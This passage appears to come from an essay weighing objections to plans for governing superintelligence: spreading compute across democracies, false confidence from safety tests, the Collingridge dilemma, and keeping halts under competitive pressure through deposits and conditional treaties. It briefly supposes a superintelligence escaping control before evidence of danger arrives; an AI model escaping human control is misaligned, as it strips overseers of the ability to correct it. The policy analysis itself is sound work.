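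MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for any one group to seize control. But more governments would then have to agree before a halt could work. Planners therefore can't have both the widest distribution of power and the quickest halt, though the wider distribution may be worth the delay.

Power can also become concentrated without a plan. Guterres said in Barbados that power is already moving from states to a small number of companies and people. The objection is therefore a strong reason to limit what planners can do, but a weak reason to have no plan.

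### False confidence

A plan can make people feel safer than they are. Levees prevent small floods, for example, but they encourage people to build houses on the flood plain, so a flood that breaks through does more damage. Similarly, safety tests and inspectors might persuade governments to allow a superintelligence they would otherwise have refused.

Suppose that without a plan there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is built. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 10%. A plan that cuts the risk if it is built to 15%, but raises the chance of building it to 80%, increases the overall risk to 12%. To lower the overall risk, the plan would have to cut the risk if it is built to below 12.5%.

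The Paris Call offers some evidence for this concern. It presents independent evaluation partly as a way to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". Wider adoption of today's AI can contribute to superintelligence indirectly, by bringing in money that developers can spend on building it.

The best reply is to make approval hard to get, as a conditional prohibition would. People who think no test could be good enough will still reject any plan that allows approval, and they are right to, given their assumptions.

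### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s. Half a century later, when strong evidence had accumulated that it harmed children, engines and refineries depended on lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

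AI seems to fit this pattern, since nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, and businesses depend on AI more every year. But the dilemma is mainly an objection to detailed plans made too early. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A government can require companies to register large clusters of chips without knowing which models will be dangerous, and can repeal the rule if it proves useless. Triggered commitments also help, because they delay the most drastic action until there is evidence that it is needed.

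Thresholds for halting development don't remove the problem completely, because somebody has to guess in advance what evidence of danger will look like. People were able to correct the mistake of leaded petrol even after decades of harm, but if superintelligence escaped control, clear evidence of danger might arrive only when it was too late to correct the mistake. This is a reason to set thresholds low and revise them often, even though some halts would prove unnecessary.

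### Plans under competition

People often abandon plans when keeping them becomes hard. On Everest in May 1996, members of two guided parties kept climbing after they should have turned back. They had paid a great deal to be there, and the summit was close. A storm caught them on the way down, and five of them died. A company a few weeks from superintelligence would be under far greater pressure to continue, as would a government that thought its rival was about to build it first.

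A plan is more likely to last if nobody gains by breaking it. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by ignoring a halt and has a 50% chance of getting caught. It could expect to lose money by cheating if getting caught meant forfeiting a deposit of more than $20 billion. Investors paid Anthropic about four times that amount in its share sale, so a deposit of this size isn't absurd. The deposit would be much less of a deterrent to a company that expected superintelligence to make it richer than any other, and would hardly deter a state that feared conquest.

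Companies and states could also make promises that take effect only when enough rivals have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs and similar chemicals, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. This kind of promise works well in a trust dilemma because nobody has to go first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by cheating after everyone had joined, so the agreement would also need inspections and penalties.

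Macron suggested a similar penalty in November, when he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. If the European Union adopted that rule, companies that sell there would have a strong commercial reason to comply, but the rule would put little pressure on a military project with no customers.
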